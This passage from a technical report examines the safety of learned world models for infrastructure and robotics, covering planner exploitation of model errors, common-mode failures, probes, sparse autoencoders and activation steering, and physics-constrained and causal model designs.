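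steps. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 1$, that is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101. Planning further ahead may still work, but the guarantee no longer covers it.

### Remedies and their limits

A common defence is an ensemble, several models trained separately to predict the same thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats disagreement among them as a warning that they may be extrapolating beyond their data. A pessimistic planner turns this warning into a penalty,

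$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda u,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ the disagreement or another measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. A harsher version, MOReL, ends the imagined rollout when it enters a region of high uncertainty.

In the Wall task, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five models and raised success from 39% to 61%, which still left more than a third of the problems unsolved. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, and models trained on the same faulty data can easily share one. Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite COMBO, a study of learning from fixed datasets, which found that unreliable estimates impaired performance in some settings.

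Rejecting plans that look unusual, another defence, failed in Tian and colleagues' tests because the planner had already selected for futures that looked normal. The predicted end of a failing plan was usually as close to the training data as a real picture would be, and scores that relied on the prediction were little better than chance at separating good plans from bad ones. Limiting each action to the range seen in training raised success on Wall to 52%, but it did not help in a robot-arm task, where the failing plans mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

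Their remedy uses a small network to infer which actions would produce the predicted states, and penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. Success on Wall rose to 76%. On planners that already had little trouble, the check did not significantly improve success, and in one case success dropped from 67% to 52%. The check needs to be tested on each planner before use.

*Back on Track* (2026) keeps the search close to the actions an existing controller would take, which avoids implausible actions but may also exclude an unusual one needed in an emergency. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the model on the trajectories the planner produces, which requires finding out what the planner's strange actions really do. A simulator can easily show this, but operators have few chances to test them on a working power grid. Chen and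 Zhu see the same obstacle in medicine, where doctors cannot undo a treatment to try another.

Frequent replanning helps too. When the Wall planner stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan from where the agent had ended up, it solved 88% of the problems. A simulated agent on the wrong side of a wall can try again. The tank's controller can also correct a bad valve setting a minute later, but only if the water hasn't reached the brim.

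### When the same model sets the exam

Some numbers show how large an error can stay hidden when developers train and test a controller in the same world model, as in the example from Zhang and colleagues of a model that understates skidding in rain. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the real friction on a wet road is 0.4 but the model behaves as if it were 0.7. A controller that learns to stop within 50 metres can then drive at about 94 kilometres an hour. In the simulated exam it stops in 50 metres every time. On the real road it needs about 88.

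Running more simulated tests would make the result look more certain but no more correct, and any failure rate estimated from them would be too low. Varying the roads and traffic would not help if the friction stayed the same. One braking test on a real wet road would expose the error.

A buyer may find it hard to test a system independently of its vendor. Zhang and colleagues describe a public agency that wants to check a self-driving shuttle in rare and dangerous situations, which it can do at scale only in simulation. The most useful simulator is often the vendor's own, because it includes proprietary details of the sensors and known faults. The agency may then be unable to tell whether the shuttle is robust or does well only under conditions the vendor selected.

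### One model, many operators

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause disables several things that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose two neighbouring utilities each badly underestimate demand on one day in 100, and each counts on buying electricity from the other when that happens. If their errors are independent, both run short on one day in 10,000. If they use the same forecasting model and it fails in the same weather, both may run short on one day in 100.

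Zhang and colleagues expect flaws in a widely used world model to spread "silently, at scale" to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it. They argue this from how the models work and don't offer a measured case. The problem predates machine learning. A 1996 outage exposed faults in the conventional models that grid planners in western North America used. Sharing a model also has benefits, because an error that one operator discovers can be fixed for everyone, although all operators have the error until then.

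Common-mode failures can also occur inside a single plant. If the tank's overflow alarm took the water level from the same latent state as the planner, it would have stayed silent as the water rose, while a separately wired float switch would have gone off.

### What opacity adds

A conventional simulator can also be wrong about all these things, but if an operator's screen had shown "estimated inflow: 0" while water was audibly pouring into the tank, someone might have noticed the error. In a learned latent state, the same mistaken estimate has no label, so the first visible sign of the error could be the overflow.

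The faulty model in the Wall task shows how long an error can stay hidden. Tian and colleagues traced the failures to the public training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both, and predicted only half the actual change in position for each action. Its error on held-out data still looked normal, presumably because that data had the same fault. Replanning also hid many of the bad plans.

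A gap between a prediction and what happened shows that something is wrong, but finding the cause is harder. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment that used such gaps to detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. But a gap could also come from a changed machine, a late sensor reading or a command that the motors never carried out. To tell these causes apart, investigators need records of the observations, the model's internal state, the plans considered and the actions carried out. If the model is a black box, they may have a record of its internal state but be unable to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the difficulty of finding the cause also complicates liability, since the fault may lie with whoever built the model, chose the sensors or used the system outside the setting where it was tested.

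Tian and colleagues confirmed their diagnosis without decoding the model's internals. They retrained the model on corrected position labels, and its success rate rose from 39% to 82%. On a subset of 50 problems, retraining with the corrected labels reached 84%, while the same retraining with the original labels reached only 42%, so the improvement came from the corrected labels and not the extra training. They had advantages that an infrastructure operator may lack, including open data, a simulator that gave the true positions and the freedom to fail hundreds of times.

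Retraining a world model can fix one error but cause another problem. Correcting an equation may take one new number, but retraining can change millions of weights, and the model can lose other abilities in the process. Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether world models stay safe through repeated updates, because the studies they reviewed mostly tested whether a model could still do its earlier tasks. A model might still do those tasks while taking more risks.

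## Inspecting a trained model

An auditor may want to know whether a world model represents a train's speed, and whether its forecast depends on that speed. A deep network computes in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. Anyone with access to the network can record these intermediate numbers, called activations. To investigate the auditor's questions, researchers can train a probe to recover a known quantity from the activations, use a sparse autoencoder to split them into candidate features, or alter an activation and see how the prediction changes.

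### Probes

A probe needs examples with known answers. The auditor might run the model on 1,000 clips of passing trains, each labelled with a speed from trackside radar, and save one layer's activations for every clip. The model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, estimates the speed as a weighted sum of the activations,

$$\hat y = c \cdot z + b,$$

where $z$ is the list of activations and the auditor fits the weights $c$ and the constant $b$ to the labels. The result is a score on clips that the auditor held back from the fitting.

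A high score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the layer, at least for clips like those tested. A low score could mean that the information is missing, that it is present in a form this probe can't extract, or that there were too few clips.

### Looking for velocity in a video model

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of two video encoders: V-JEPA 2, in three sizes, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of video. The first test used IntPhys, a set of simulated clips in matched pairs. Objects behave normally in one clip of each pair, while in the other an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone, or a trajectory reverses. The two clips are identical until a single break point, so texture and colour provide little information about which one is impossible.

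Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible clips with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% at all three model sizes. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not reliably show one. Accuracy then peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. An auditor who probed only the last layer would therefore underestimate the information the encoder had extracted. Probing only the middle layers might lead an auditor to overestimate how much of that information was available to the forecast, because it had partly faded by the encoder's output.

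Joseph and colleagues tested which physical quantities the encoders represent, using videos of a simulated ball seen from above. In 392 clips, the ball moved at constant velocity, in 8 directions, at 7 speeds and from 7 starting points. In another 280, it accelerated from rest. Probes could recover speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could recover direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the encoder.

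Information about direction was also spread very widely across the activations. The researchers trained a probe, removed the component of the activations it had used, and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until nothing readable was left. At the one-third mark, this took roughly 40 to 50 rounds for direction and about 20 for the possible-or-impossible judgement.

Joseph and colleagues then compared the part of the activation space that encodes motion with the part that encodes the plausibility judgement. The angles between them averaged 69 to 83 degrees, where 90 would mean they had nothing in common. The direction probes' space captured 7–13% of the judgement probes' space, which is what two random spaces of those sizes would share. The researchers conclude that the encoder does not reuse direction when it judges plausibility. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the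 angles can support, because a network could compute the judgement from direction and store the result in a different part of the space. The two abilities do share some computation. When the researchers stopped patches of video from drawing on their nearest neighbours in space and time at this depth, the $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 62%, while the ability to classify still images barely changed.

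Such a model has no single velocity variable that an auditor could put on a dashboard with an alarm limit. Erasing the component used by the best probe leaves dozens of others that carry the same information. The auditor can still train a probe to estimate velocity, but has to report which layer the estimate came from and can't assume that the model's other outputs depend on it. The auditor also has to test the probe on footage from the site. In CLEVRER, a set of simulated scenes with several moving objects, the $R^2$ of probes for the velocity of individual objects showed the same rise with depth but never exceeded about 0.35.

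### When the probe does the work

A more flexible probe usually scores higher, but it may owe part of the score to its own calculations. Recall the train model that stores position and speed as the mixtures $u = 300$ and $w = 160$. A linear probe can recover the speed as $2w - u = 20$ metres per second. Now suppose the auditor wants the stopping distance of a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared. A small neural network trained as a probe could learn

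$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2w - u)^2 = 200 \text{ metres}$$

and be right every time, although nothing in the model has ever computed a stopping distance. The probe squared the speed itself.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of probe can matter by comparing three kinds on the same frozen models. A linear probe and a small multi-layer network (MLP) each received one averaged list of activations per clip. A temporal attentive probe received the whole sequence and had its own attention layers, so it could compare different moments in the clip.

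The Minimal Video Pairs benchmark consists of similar-looking clips with opposite answers, and a pair counts as correct only if the probe gets both clips right. Guessing each clip independently would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. The same V-JEPA network can look weak or nearly perfect at intuitive physics, depending on the probe. Across the V-JEPA family, linear probes got 43–48% of pairs right, MLP probes 72–88% and temporal probes 92.5–95%.

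Punzo and colleagues ran several controls on the temporal probe. When they retrained it on randomly shuffled labels, the V-JEPA scores fell to between 9% and 17%, so the probe was not just memorising the benchmark. Replacing each clip with a single repeated frame lowered the scores by 72 to 84 percentage points, which rules out static appearance as the main cue. The results on their other benchmark, IntPhys2, are less clear. Shuffling the frames made no difference to the temporal probe on V-JEPA 2.1, so its score there may rest on cues that have little to do with the order of events. The test set also had only 51 scenes, and some scores varied by more than ten points between training runs.

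None of these controls shows whether the model or the probe computed the physics. If a network merely preserved the position of everything in each frame, a temporal probe could compute the motion from those positions. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's capacity limits what they can attribute to the model.

A more direct check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, because without this baseline a model can seem to have learned something that was already in the input. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) did this in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, using a toy environment called Rayworld, where two discs drift across a plane and the model sees only a one-dimensional strip of pixels. An MLP probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities very well from a trained model. On all but one version of Rayworld, it did almost as well on the random network,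 scoring within 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exception was a version in which discs disappear for up to 12 frames, so the model has to keep track of their positions without seeing them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder works without labels. It takes activations recorded over many runs and learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, such that a few of them added together approximately reproduce any list of activations $\mathbf v$:

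$$\mathbf v \approx \alpha_1 \mathbf w_1 + \alpha_2 \mathbf w_2 + \dots + \alpha_n \mathbf w_n + \mathbf b, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_j \text{ non-zero.}$$

Here each $\mathbf w_j$ is a feature, $\alpha_j$ is how strongly it is active and $\mathbf b$ is a constant. Researchers use the autoencoder because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and they hope that combinations of neurons will be easier to interpret. A person then has to look at when each feature is active and decide what it stands for.

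Weather models are a good place to look for interpretable features, because the features can be compared with decades of labelled storms. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) examines GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and keeps 512 numbers at each. The researchers ran it on 40 years of weather records, saved the activations halfway through the network, and trained an autoencoder on them with 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point.

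One feature was active around tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 would mean it was active at every cyclone point and nowhere else. The best single neuron scored 0.01. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so 0.48 is far better than chance, but the feature is still a mediocre detector. A feature that missed about half of the cyclone points, and was wrong about half of the time when it was active, would get roughly the same score.

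Two other features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette think the model infers the ice from other variables, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation. Many things at the poles vary with the seasons, and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of GraphCast also produced features with daily and seasonal cycles. Those features mostly marked out regions of the globe, however, and looked much less like weather.

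Some features were unrelated to the weather and instead followed the layout of GraphCast's mesh, in which some points have longer-range connections than others. It is not known whether these features harm the forecast, but an inspection should find features like them. They could help locate the cause of a forecast error that repeats at particular mesh points, which would be hard to explain from weather data alone.

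The dictionary depends on the autoencoder's design and training as well as on the model. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) reports that standard autoencoders can leave features that are never active, duplicate one another or blend several physical mechanisms. Its remedy gives each feature its own learned response curve, and on the weather model SONNY 95.2% of the resulting features were active. This makes the dictionary less wasteful, but an active feature can still be meaningless. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) cites a study of how features change with the random starting point of the autoencoder's training, and another whose title denies that sparse autoencoders find "canonical units of analysis". If an autoencoder trained on a grid model yields no feature for voltage collapse, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model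 doesn't represent it. A second autoencoder might find such a feature, or the information might be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

### Changing a number and watching the forecast

Probes and autoencoders find correlations. To test whether an internal quantity affects the forecast, an auditor has to change it while the model runs. The auditor chooses where in the network to intervene and what change to make, predicts the effect, and then compares the new forecast with the original. If the forecast changes as predicted, the auditor has causal evidence that the edited quantity affects the forecast in the cases tested.

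The edit is easy to get wrong. Suppose an auditor wants to slow the train from 20 to 10 metres per second inside the model that stores $u$ and $w$. The speed probe is $2w - u$. The smallest change that lowers it to 10 gives $u = 302$ and $w = 156$, but this also moves the position, $3u - 5w$, from 100 metres to 126. After one second the model will predict 136 metres instead of 110, and the auditor may blame the model for an error that the edit caused. The correct edit, $u = 250$ and $w = 130$, keeps the position at 100 metres, but the auditor could not find it from the speed probe alone.

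MacMillan and Ouellette intervened on GraphCast's cyclone feature in a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida starting on 28 August 2021. At every step, they scaled the feature up or down by 5%, 10% or 50%, leaving unchanged the part of the activations that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce. Scaling the feature up gave the hurricane stronger winds and lower pressure, while scaling it down made the storm milder. The storm kept roughly to its path and died out over land in every case except the 50% increase, which produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

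They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push from the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward forces on the rotating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v.$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the wind speed around it, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. For moderate edits, the winds calculated from the pressure field matched the winds in the forecast, so the edits changed the pressure field as well as the winds. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the feature captures a real concept of a cyclone or whether the later layers repaired an unphysical edit. Either way, the test shows that the feature influences the strength of the storm, but not that the model relies on this feature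 alone.

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of Walrus, a model that the research collaboration Polymathic AI trained on simulations of fluids, exploding stars and other systems. They averaged the activations over simulations of swirling flow and subtracted the average for smooth flow. Adding this difference while the model ran produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it smoothed out a swirling one. Other differences made a fluid mix faster or sped up the whole simulation. The vortex difference also worked on other systems. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid vortices, it turned drifting spots into spirals.

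The spirals may mean that Walrus has learned a general concept of rotation, as Fear and colleagues suggest, or only what swirls look like. The researchers also leave open whether the model simulates a consistent altered flow when a vortex is induced or only adjusts the output cosmetically. Vortices tended to appear where one would expect them, such as along shock fronts, but forcing one into a flow far from swirling distorted the pressure and velocity fields in unphysical ways. In one setting, subtracting the vortex pattern swapped the high- and low-pressure regions, when the pressure should have evened out.

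### Readable but not used

Suppose a model of the water tank stores the level twice, in $z_1$ and $z_2$, but its dynamics model uses only $z_1$. A probe could decode the level perfectly from $z_2$. If an auditor set $z_2$ to 3.15 metres, the probe would indicate a nearly full tank, but the forecast would not change.

Brodjian and colleagues looked for this gap with small transformers trained on Rayworld and on versions of Othello with simpler rules. They changed one disc's position or one token's colour in the true environment, made the matching edit inside the model, and compared the model's next prediction with what the environment did next. In their edit score, +1 means the prediction matches the edited environment and −1 means it matches the unedited one. They made some edits through a linear probe, as in the train example, and others with an inverse map, a network they trained to take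 the true state and generate a complete set of activations to write into one layer.

| Environment | Probe score (1 is perfect) | Edit through the linear probe | Edit through the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello with simpler placement | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello with simpler placement and no flipping | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Rayworld | 0.87 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

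In Othello without flipping, the probe score was the highest of the four, yet no edit worked reliably. The scores for the failed edits in the simplified games varied noticeably between training runs. In Rayworld, when the researchers edited the activations so that the probe gave exactly the new position, the predicted frame did not follow, so the probe's output is not enough to confirm that an edit worked. The inverse map succeeded, but apparently by writing in a half-finished picture of the next frame rather than the position of a disc. An auditor could therefore control a model's forecast without having found the variable the engineers had in mind.

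Training can narrow the gap. Brodjian and colleagues changed one version of Rayworld so that each frame came from a new viewpoint, which the model received only after it had computed its latent state. That state therefore had to work for every possible viewpoint. The score for edits made through the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

Some steering studies check their edits only with a probe, which doesn't show whether the model uses the edited quantity. Joseph and colleagues tried to change V-JEPA 2's representation of a ball's direction of motion to 90 degrees. Editing the component along a single probe had little effect, but editing the components along 20 probes reduced the average error from 83 degrees to 12, as measured by a separate probe trained on other clips. The separate probe makes this a fairly careful test of whether the representation changed, but they did not test whether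 the model then predicted a ball moving in the new direction.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) makes the stronger claim that physical reasoning is "directly steerable" in VideoMAE, an earlier and smaller relative of VideoMAE-v2. Alam's evidence comes from a linear probe trained on layer 5 to tell possible from impossible IntPhys clips, which it did with about 70% accuracy. When Alam added the probe's own weight vector to the activations, the probe's estimated probability that a clip was impossible rose to 100%. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0%.

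At layer 5, the change in the probe's score follows from arithmetic. If the score is $c \cdot z + b$, adding $\alpha c / \lVert c \rVert$ to $z$ raises it by $\alpha \lVert c \rVert$ for every clip, regardless of how the model represents physics. Because the probe reads layer 5, edits in later layers cannot affect its score. Alam's finding that the same edit had no effect in layers 6 to 11 therefore doesn't support his conclusion that the physics representation sits at layer 5 or earlier. The experiment does show that edits in layers 0 to 4 carry through to layer 5. VideoMAE, as Alam used it, generates no video, so there was no forecast to check.

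### What inspection adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a railway wants to use a camera-based world model to predict where an approaching train will stop. Its safety case might include the claim that the model uses the train's speed to make this prediction. A probe could support the claim if it recovers speed from the layer that feeds the prediction, on footage from that line, and does so clearly better than the same probe on an untrained network. An intervention could then halve the model's internal estimate of speed without changing its estimate of position. At constant braking, the predicted stopping distance should fall to a quarter, from 200 metres to 50. If this happens for many trains, the railway has good evidence that the prediction depends on speed in roughly the right way.

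The railway could also film slower trains and check the model's forecasts, which requires no access to its internals. This is simpler and often more convincing, because real footage can't put the model into an internal state it would never reach by itself. Internal edits are more useful for quantities that are hard to vary, such as the strength of a hurricane.

Unfavourable inspection results can be easier to act on than favourable ones. If even a flexible probe, trained on plenty of labelled footage, can't distinguish loaded wagons from empty ones, the railway shouldn't rely on the model to allow for weight. The information could still be there in a form the probe missed, but it is now up to the supplier to show that the model uses it. Likewise, if a feature follows the camera's position rather than the train, testers have a reason to move the camera and see whether the forecast changes.

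Inspection can't currently support the claim that the model relies only on speed, weight and braking force. Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for, autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, and an intervention tests one change at a time. All three methods could miss a shortcut that nobody suspected. The results also no longer apply once the supplier retrains the model.

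Methods for inspecting trained world models have little track record in safety-critical infrastructure. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), an open-source platform for training and comparing world models, treats audits before real-world deployment as paramount but notes that researchers still lack reliable baselines. Most of the evidence so far comes from board games, simulated balls and drifting discs. Of the models studied, GraphCast is the closest to a tool that people rely on for safety, and the best feature researchers found in it for identifying cyclones scored 0.48.

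A flawless inspection could show, for example, that the model's forecast responds correctly to speed on this line in daylight. The railway would still have to compare predictions with where trains actually stopped to find out how often the forecast is wrong by more than 50 metres.

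## Building models with physically meaningful parts

An auditor of a finished model has to work out what its internal numbers represent. Developers can reduce some of that work by deciding before training what certain numbers will mean, or which physical laws the predictions must obey. Their methods range from a mild penalty on predictions that break a physical law to an explicit map of causes and effects.

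### A penalty or a guarantee

Suppose a pump moves water from tank A to tank B through a closed pipe, and a model has to predict the volume in each tank a minute ahead. No water enters or leaves, so the total should not change. The simplest way to build this in is to add a penalty to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum \Big[(\hat A' - A')^2 + (\hat B' - B')^2 + \lambda\,(\hat A' + \hat B' - A - B)^2\Big]$$

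Here $A$ and $B$ are the present volumes, $A'$ and $B'$ are the recorded volumes a minute later, and hats mark predictions. The first two terms measure the error against the records. The last term measures how much water the model creates or destroys, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight. Researchers call this a physics-informed loss. It is a soft constraint because training can produce a model that creates or destroys a little water but fits the records better.

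With a hard constraint, the network predicts only the amount pumped, $\hat q$, and fixed code does the rest:

$$\hat A' = A - \hat q, \qquad \hat B' = B + \hat q$$

The total stays at $A + B$ for any value of $\hat q$, and therefore for any weights the network might have.

Soft and hard constraints give different results when the data are imperfect. Suppose the pump moves 1 cubic metre a minute, but the sensor in tank B registers only 97% of any rise. The records then show 1.00 cubic metre leaving A and 0.97 arriving in B. With $\lambda = 1$, the best fit to the soft objective takes 0.99 from A and adds 0.98 to B, so the model loses ten litres every minute. The loss is $0.03/(1 + 2\lambda)$ cubic metres, so raising $\lambda$ to 100 cuts it to about 0.15 litres, but no finite penalty removes it. The penalty also acts only during training, so nothing limits the violation in conditions that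 the training data did not cover. The hard-constrained model fits 0.985 for both tanks and loses no water under any conditions.

Thorpe and colleagues observe that physics-informed losses and physics-inspired architectures often amount to soft constraints. When a vendor calls a model "physics-informed", as ThinkLabs does with its grid model, a buyer still has to ask which physical laws the model can violate and by how much.

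A hard constraint is reliable only if the law it enforces holds for the system being modelled. The records would look the same if the sensor in tank B were accurate and the pipe leaked 30 litres a minute. An unconstrained model would learn the leak, but the hard-constrained model cannot represent one, so it would overestimate the water reaching tank B for as long as the leak lasted.

### Keeping the known equations

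Engineers often know most of the physics and lack only a part that is too small, too complicated or too slow to compute. A hybrid model keeps the known equations and learns the remainder:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta t\,\big[\Phi(x_t) + \Psi_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is a list of named physical quantities, $\Phi$ is the rate of change that the known equations give, and $\Psi_\theta$ is a neural network's correction.

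*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval et al., 2024) describes Google's NeuralGCM, which applies this idea to the atmosphere. A conventional solver computes large-scale changes in wind, temperature, pressure and moisture. It cannot resolve clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell, so a neural network computes their effect on the same quantities for each vertical column of air. The developers trained the network while it ran with the solver, comparing forecasts with historical weather at lead times that grew from six hours to five days. The network therefore learned corrections that work over many steps.

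Researchers had to search thousands of GraphCast's features to find one that resembled a cyclone, whereas NeuralGCM is designed with a variable that represents wind. Its column network is still a black box, but the network's corrections are in physical units, so an auditor can see how large they are. If the correction to the temperature is usually a small share of the total change and suddenly becomes most of it, the forecast has come to depend on the black-box network.

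A model that includes some physical equations can still violate them, because a learned correction can add heat or remove water unless the developers constrain it too.

In robotics, Chen and Zhu describe PIN-WM, which contains the equations for rigid bodies and fits their physical parameters to data. RoboScape contains no such equations. It learns to predict video, depth and the motion of key points together, and the only physical constraint is that the three predictions must agree.

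### Latent variables with names

Physical equations are of little use to a camera-based model until something converts its images into the quantities in those equations. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao et al., 2025) proposes using the latent state to represent these quantities. It distinguishes models whose latent variables have explicit physical meanings from models that only use physics to improve learning.

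The first principle is to divide the latent state by function, with a separate encoder for each part. A driving model might have one part for the motion of the vehicle and its inanimate surroundings, one for interactions with other road users, and one for everything else that matters. An engineer has to choose the parts.

The second principle concerns how the latent state should respond when the input changes. If $f$ is a change to the picture and $g$ the corresponding change to the latent state, the encoder should satisfy

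$$e(f(x)) = g(e(x)).$$

If someone shifts a train in an image by the equivalent of five metres, the latent position should move by five metres and the latent speed should stay the same. If someone only brightens the image, neither should change. Which changes should matter depends on the task. Peper and colleagues point out that an ordinary driving controller can ignore a clouded sky, while a backup controller for bad weather may need to detect it.

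The third principle is to use whatever labels exist. With exact measurements, developers can train a latent number to match them directly. With only a rough range for the position, they can penalise values outside it, and they can also penalise jerky motion with the term

$$\sum_t \lVert p_t - 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2} \rVert^2,$$

which is zero for an object moving at constant speed. This last penalty needs care in a safety setting. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared, filmed once a second, contributes a full square metre to the sum at every step even if the model has its position exactly right. The term therefore pushes hardest against accurate estimates during an emergency stop.

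The fourth principle is to generate the picture in pieces, with a small network for each region, so that verification software can check the networks one at a time.

Peper and colleagues tested these ideas on two simple simulations, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander. Splitting the encoder reduced the error in predicting physical states over longer horizons. Training the encoder to respond correctly to shifts and rotations and estimating the unlabelled velocities from positions and angles each reduced the error at every horizon. However, the baseline was already partly interpretable, because the first few of its 64 latent numbers had physical labels. The experiments therefore support adding structure to a model that already has some, but they did not compare structured models with an ordinary black box.

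A world model can in principle learn physical variables without labels. The LeJEPA theorem guarantees recovery up to a rotation, and *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (Tech Times, 2026) reports an accompanying experiment on a simulated two-jointed robot arm. The researchers recovered the joint angles with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 when the training data covered the possible positions evenly, but never above 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. Records from a power station or a railway are probably closer to the second case, because operators keep the equipment within a narrow range. Infrastructure developers who want named variables will usually need labels.

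### One question at a time

Thorpe and colleagues propose building a separate model for each question rather than using one set of variables for every purpose. Each model uses the simplest description that includes everything that could change the answer. A navigation model may need only free space and the robot's position, while a pouring model needs the liquid's viscosity. A model's parts can be equations, simulators or learned networks.

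In one demonstration, researchers tested whether a truck could cross a flooded road. They began with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the area from aerial images, which showed the shape of the ground but contained no physics. They treated the terrain as solid, used its elevation to work out where water would collect, and added a fluid simulation and a rigid truck. The model then checked water depth, drag, loss of traction and stability, and the truck failed the safety condition.

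An emergency planner could follow and dispute that answer step by step. Thorpe and colleagues list what the aerial images could not establish, including the speed of the current, the road's grip and the firmness of the ground beneath it. They recommend that such a model give a conditional answer when an unknown like these could reverse the result. The demonstration shows how to assemble the model, but nobody tested its verdict with a real truck.

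An early version of the proposed "orchestrator", the software that would choose the parts, could work conservatively from a library of known physical descriptions and return no answer when the data fit several of them. Until someone builds it, an engineer must choose the parts, and the result looks much like conventional simulation with learned components.

### Causes as well as variables

*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes between a predictor that estimates what is likely to happen next, a representation that turns observations into usable variables, and a causal model that specifies the mechanisms connecting those variables. Naming a latent variable improves the representation but does not establish which variables cause which.

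A structural causal model gives each variable its own equation,

$$x_i = f_i(\text{causes of } x_i,\ u_i),$$

where $u_i$ stands for influences outside the model. To compute the effect of an intervention, the user replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the rest alone.

Take a driverless shuttle that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and detect obstacles 50 metres away. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop within that distance from a speed $v$ if

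$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le D,$$

where $a$ is the braking rate and $D$ the detection distance. That allows about 80 kilometres an hour. If falling snow halves the detection distance, the limit drops to about 57. The shuttle's logs might not reveal this, because a shuttle that always slowed down in snow may have had no more collisions there than anywhere else. In the causal model, an engineer can fix the speed at 80, reduce the detection distance and see at once that the shuttle no longer stops in time.

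A group at the University of York wants to use such models for safety assurance. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that predictive models usually omit operating assumptions, uncertainty limits and safety constraints. The perception system, simulator, runtime monitor and safety case may then be based on different definitions of acceptable risk. The group proposes a structural causal world model (SCWM), a machine-checkable description of the conditions in which a system can operate safely. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) combine causal links with symbolic constraints and probabilities in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*. They want engineers to be able to trace a hazard to its causes, derive safety requirements from it and tighten those requirements when conditions change.

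An SCWM is thus mainly a reference for judging a system, which may well contain an ordinary learned world model. In the shuttle example, the SCWM would link snow to detection distance and detection distance to permitted speed, and a monitor could enforce the resulting limit. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with hazard analysis for autonomous driving. Their example can show that the method is usable, but confirming that the causal links are right and complete requires evidence from the road. Suppose the shuttle's SCWM omits the link between snow and grip, and braking on the snowy road is really 2 metres per second squared. The safe speed is then 36 kilometres an hour. At the SCWM's limit of 57, the shuttle needs more than 60 metres to stop, but its detection distance is only 25 metres.

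Some what-if questions may be answerable without identifying the causes. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* covers a proposal by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and Yann LeCun. In their example, a boat steers left across a river and ends up two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To estimate where it would have landed had it steered right, the method adds the same two metres to the model's prediction for steering right. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the effects of the steering and the hidden current each grow in proportion to $\Delta t$, while their interaction grows only with $\Delta t^2$, so adding them is nearly correct. Doubling the interval quadruples the neglected interaction. The method also doesn't identify what caused the two-metre error. Whether it was a current or a bent rudder makes little difference to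 the next prediction, but anyone deciding whether to repair the boat needs to know.

### Does structure cost accuracy?

Advocates of inherently interpretable models often deny that interpretability requires giving up accuracy. For world models, some measured results support this view and others contradict it.

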